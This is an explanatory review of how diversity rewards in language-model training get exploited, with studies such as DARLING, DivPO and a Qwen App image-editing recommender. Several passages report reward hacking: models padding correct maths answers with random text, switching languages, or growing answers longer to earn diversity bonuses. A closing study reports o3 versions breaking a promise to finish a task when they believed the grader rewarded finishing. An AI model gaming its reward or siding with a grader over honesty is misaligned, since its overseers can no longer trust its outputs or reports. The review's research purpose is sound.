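In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to ask questions about photographs that another model would answer wrongly. Without a reward for varied openings, the questioner relied on a few templates, such as "How many". The researchers therefore multiplied the reward for each successful question by a diversity score. Part of this score was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions with the same opening.

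When the diversity reward counted only the first word of a question as its opening, the entropy of the first two words was 0.16, the same as with no diversity reward. Counting the first two words as the opening raised it to 0.53. The researchers explain that, under the one-word reward, the model swapped words such as "What" and "How" without meaningfully changing the structure of its questions. But more varied first words should have increased the entropy of the first two words, so the one-word reward may have had little effect.

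A more useful comparison in the same study is between two versions of the questioner. Both had the same rewards for valid questions and varied meaning, but only one had the two-word reward for varied openings. That reward raised the variety of openings from 0.19 to 0.53. The Vendi score, which measured variety of meaning, fell from 68.5 to 65.0, while the number of different skills tested rose from 118 to 126. Surface variety nearly tripled with little change in content diversity, as the third claim predicts. However, the researchers wrote this reward by hand, so the result does not show that people prefer varied openings or that ordinary reward models score them higher.

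A system in Alibaba's Qwen App had a similar problem with lists. It takes a user's image and writes six suggestions for editing it, and the app displays three of them. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the verbalized sampling team) trained the system on users' clicks and tried several rewards for making the six suggestions differ.

A score based on word overlap missed suggestions that repeated an edit in synonyms. Average embedding similarity could hide a duplicate, because six suggestions form 15 pairs. If one pair is identical and the other 14 are completely dissimilar, the average similarity is only 0.07, and the list still gets 93% of the maximum diversity score. With these two measures as rewards, 28% to 30% of the output was redundant.

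The researchers then scored each list by its most similar pair of suggestions, so one repeated suggestion would reduce the score to zero. Redundancy fell to 20.8%, then to 9.6% when they also made the weight of the diversity reward increase whenever too many lists scored badly. They capped that weight because setting it too high could make the model invent unrelated objects just to make its suggestions look different.

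*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a school maths problem, then added random text to increase its diversity score. When the researchers multiplied that score by the similarity between the answer and the question, the model added text that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward model judged the whole response instead of only the final answer.

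In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), answers became extremely long because extra text earned larger diversity bonuses. A length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers worked better. That rule alone would not prevent padding after a correct answer, so it also matters whether the quality check covers the whole text.

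### Rewards for wording, meaning and distance

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward for new wording with one for new meaning. Its method, DARLING, has a model write eight answers to each prompt. A small classifier trained on NoveltyBench's human labels identifies which answers are equivalent. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is that score multiplied by its quality score. For example, if two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", those two score 2/3 for diversity and the others score 1.

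The alternative reward used the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The three trained versions used the same form of GRPO, which omits the usual step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation.

| Training reward | Distinct answers in ten | Variety of four-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 93.9% |
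| Quality only | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new wording | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × new meaning (DARLING) | 5.49 | 96.0% |

The reward for new wording recovered about 44% of the distinct answers lost when training rewarded only quality, so rewarding varied wording can also increase the number of distinct answers a model gives. DivPO kept 4.34 distinct answers on the same prompts.

In competition maths, however, the model exploited the reward for new wording by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% when training rewarded only quality and 26.9% with DARLING.

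A reward for new meaning prevents the simplest tricks, but it depends on the classifier's accuracy. DARLING's classifier agreed with people on only 78 of 100 test pairs. A separate classifier produced the table's counts of distinct answers, but it was trained on the same human labels, so the two may make similar mistakes. A model that exploited those mistakes in training could also score well in the test.

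One example in the paper shows how this could happen. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with a long justification each time. The paper describes the two Bellroy answers as "meaningfully distinct" because their reasons differ, and it notes the same habit when the model repeats a random number or an animal. Someone who wanted only a shop's name would gain nothing from the second Bellroy answer. The examples do not show how often this happens or whether the classifier rewarded it.

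*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that multiplying quality by diversity can also favour bad answers. Suppose a model gives eight answers, each with a quality score of 0.9, but seven are equivalent. Under DARLING's formula, their average reward is 0.225. Eight different answers with quality scores of only 0.3 would average 0.3, so training would favour the worse answers. This is especially harmful for prompts with only one good answer.

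Diversity rewards based on embeddings don't require labels showing which answers are equivalent, but unusual text can score well even if it isn't useful. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained models to play characters. Their method divides the answers to a prompt into small groups and gives the largest diversity bonus in each group to the answer whose embedding is farthest from the group's average. The rest of the reward comes from an LLM judge that compares answers in pairs.

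With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answers to a prompt formed 2.27 clusters on average, compared with 1.98 under ordinary GRPO and 3.28 before either kind of training. Wording was slightly less varied than under GRPO, so the extra clusters probably do not come from more varied vocabulary. But when Cao and colleagues replaced the judge's pairwise choices with ordinary quality scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67, and the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. They call this diversity "abnormally high" and conclude that the diversity reward had overwhelmed the rest of the training.

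To exclude groups of near-identical answers, their formula gives no bonus when all the answers in a group are about equally far from the average. But a perfectly varied group, in which all the answers differ equally from each other, would also earn nothing, because its answers are equally far from the average too. In a group of copies with one odd answer, the odd answer would get the full bonus.

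*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead rewards each answer's distance from its nearest neighbour, so an answer cannot score well if the group contains a close copy of it. Only answers that pass a quality check get the reward, and the method penalises excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks. These rules block several known shortcuts, but style still affects embeddings, as the reworded prompts for metaphors showed.

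Models trained to score well on diversity do not always game the reward. Readers confirmed that DivLM's stories were more varied, even though its reward relied on labels that ignored plot. Most studies of diversity rewards would be more convincing if people checked the outputs in a similar way.

### Preference tuning without a diversity reward

Ordinary preference tuning scores each answer separately, so it does not directly reward differences between answers. Synonyms, swapped openings and random text would increase a model's reward only if raters preferred them, or the reward model scored them higher, for another reason.

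Wording can stay varied while content narrows. In the DARLING experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B only for quality reduced the number of distinct answers by more than half but hardly changed the variety of four-word sequences. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31, while the variety of four-word sequences rose from 91.7% to 94.6%. The reward did not measure variety, so these results support the second claim but not the third.

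Raters can see variety within a single answer, unlike variety across answers. As a test, Zhang and colleagues trained their image-editing suggestion model with predicted clicks as the only learned reward. After 160 training steps, redundancy within each list was 0.1%, but reuse across images had reached 99.9%. Each user would have seen a varied list that was almost the same as other users' lists.

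This is close to what the third claim describes, but the reward was the average of each suggestion's separate score and gave no credit for differences within a list, so the varied lists must have been a by-product. In another run, the researchers combined the click reward with rewards for short suggestions and for staying close to the earlier model, and redundancy within lists rose from 17.2% to 28.1%. Training on clicks therefore does not reliably make lists look more varied.

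A diversity reward that applies only within a list does not solve repetition across users. The complete system reduced redundancy within lists from 17.2% to 8.8%, but reuse across images fell only from 57.3% to 54.3%.

A model might also vary its outputs because it has learned that graders like variety. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied this kind of behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The study trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader and other parties, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted. In one test, a late version broke a promise to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.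 On average, later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style. The experiments did not cover variety, and the studies of DivPO, DARLING and the Qwen App system did not test beliefs about graders. A test for variety could teach one copy of a model that its grader prefers varied wording while users want different ideas, and teach another copy the reverse.

Gaming of diversity rewards is therefore evidence that a model can learn to exploit a flawed measure of variety in its reward, but not that ordinary preference tuning creates the same incentive. Researchers could test for that incentive by comparing a reward model's scores for two answers with the same ideas, quality and length, one of which has more varied wording or a layout that makes it appear to offer more options.
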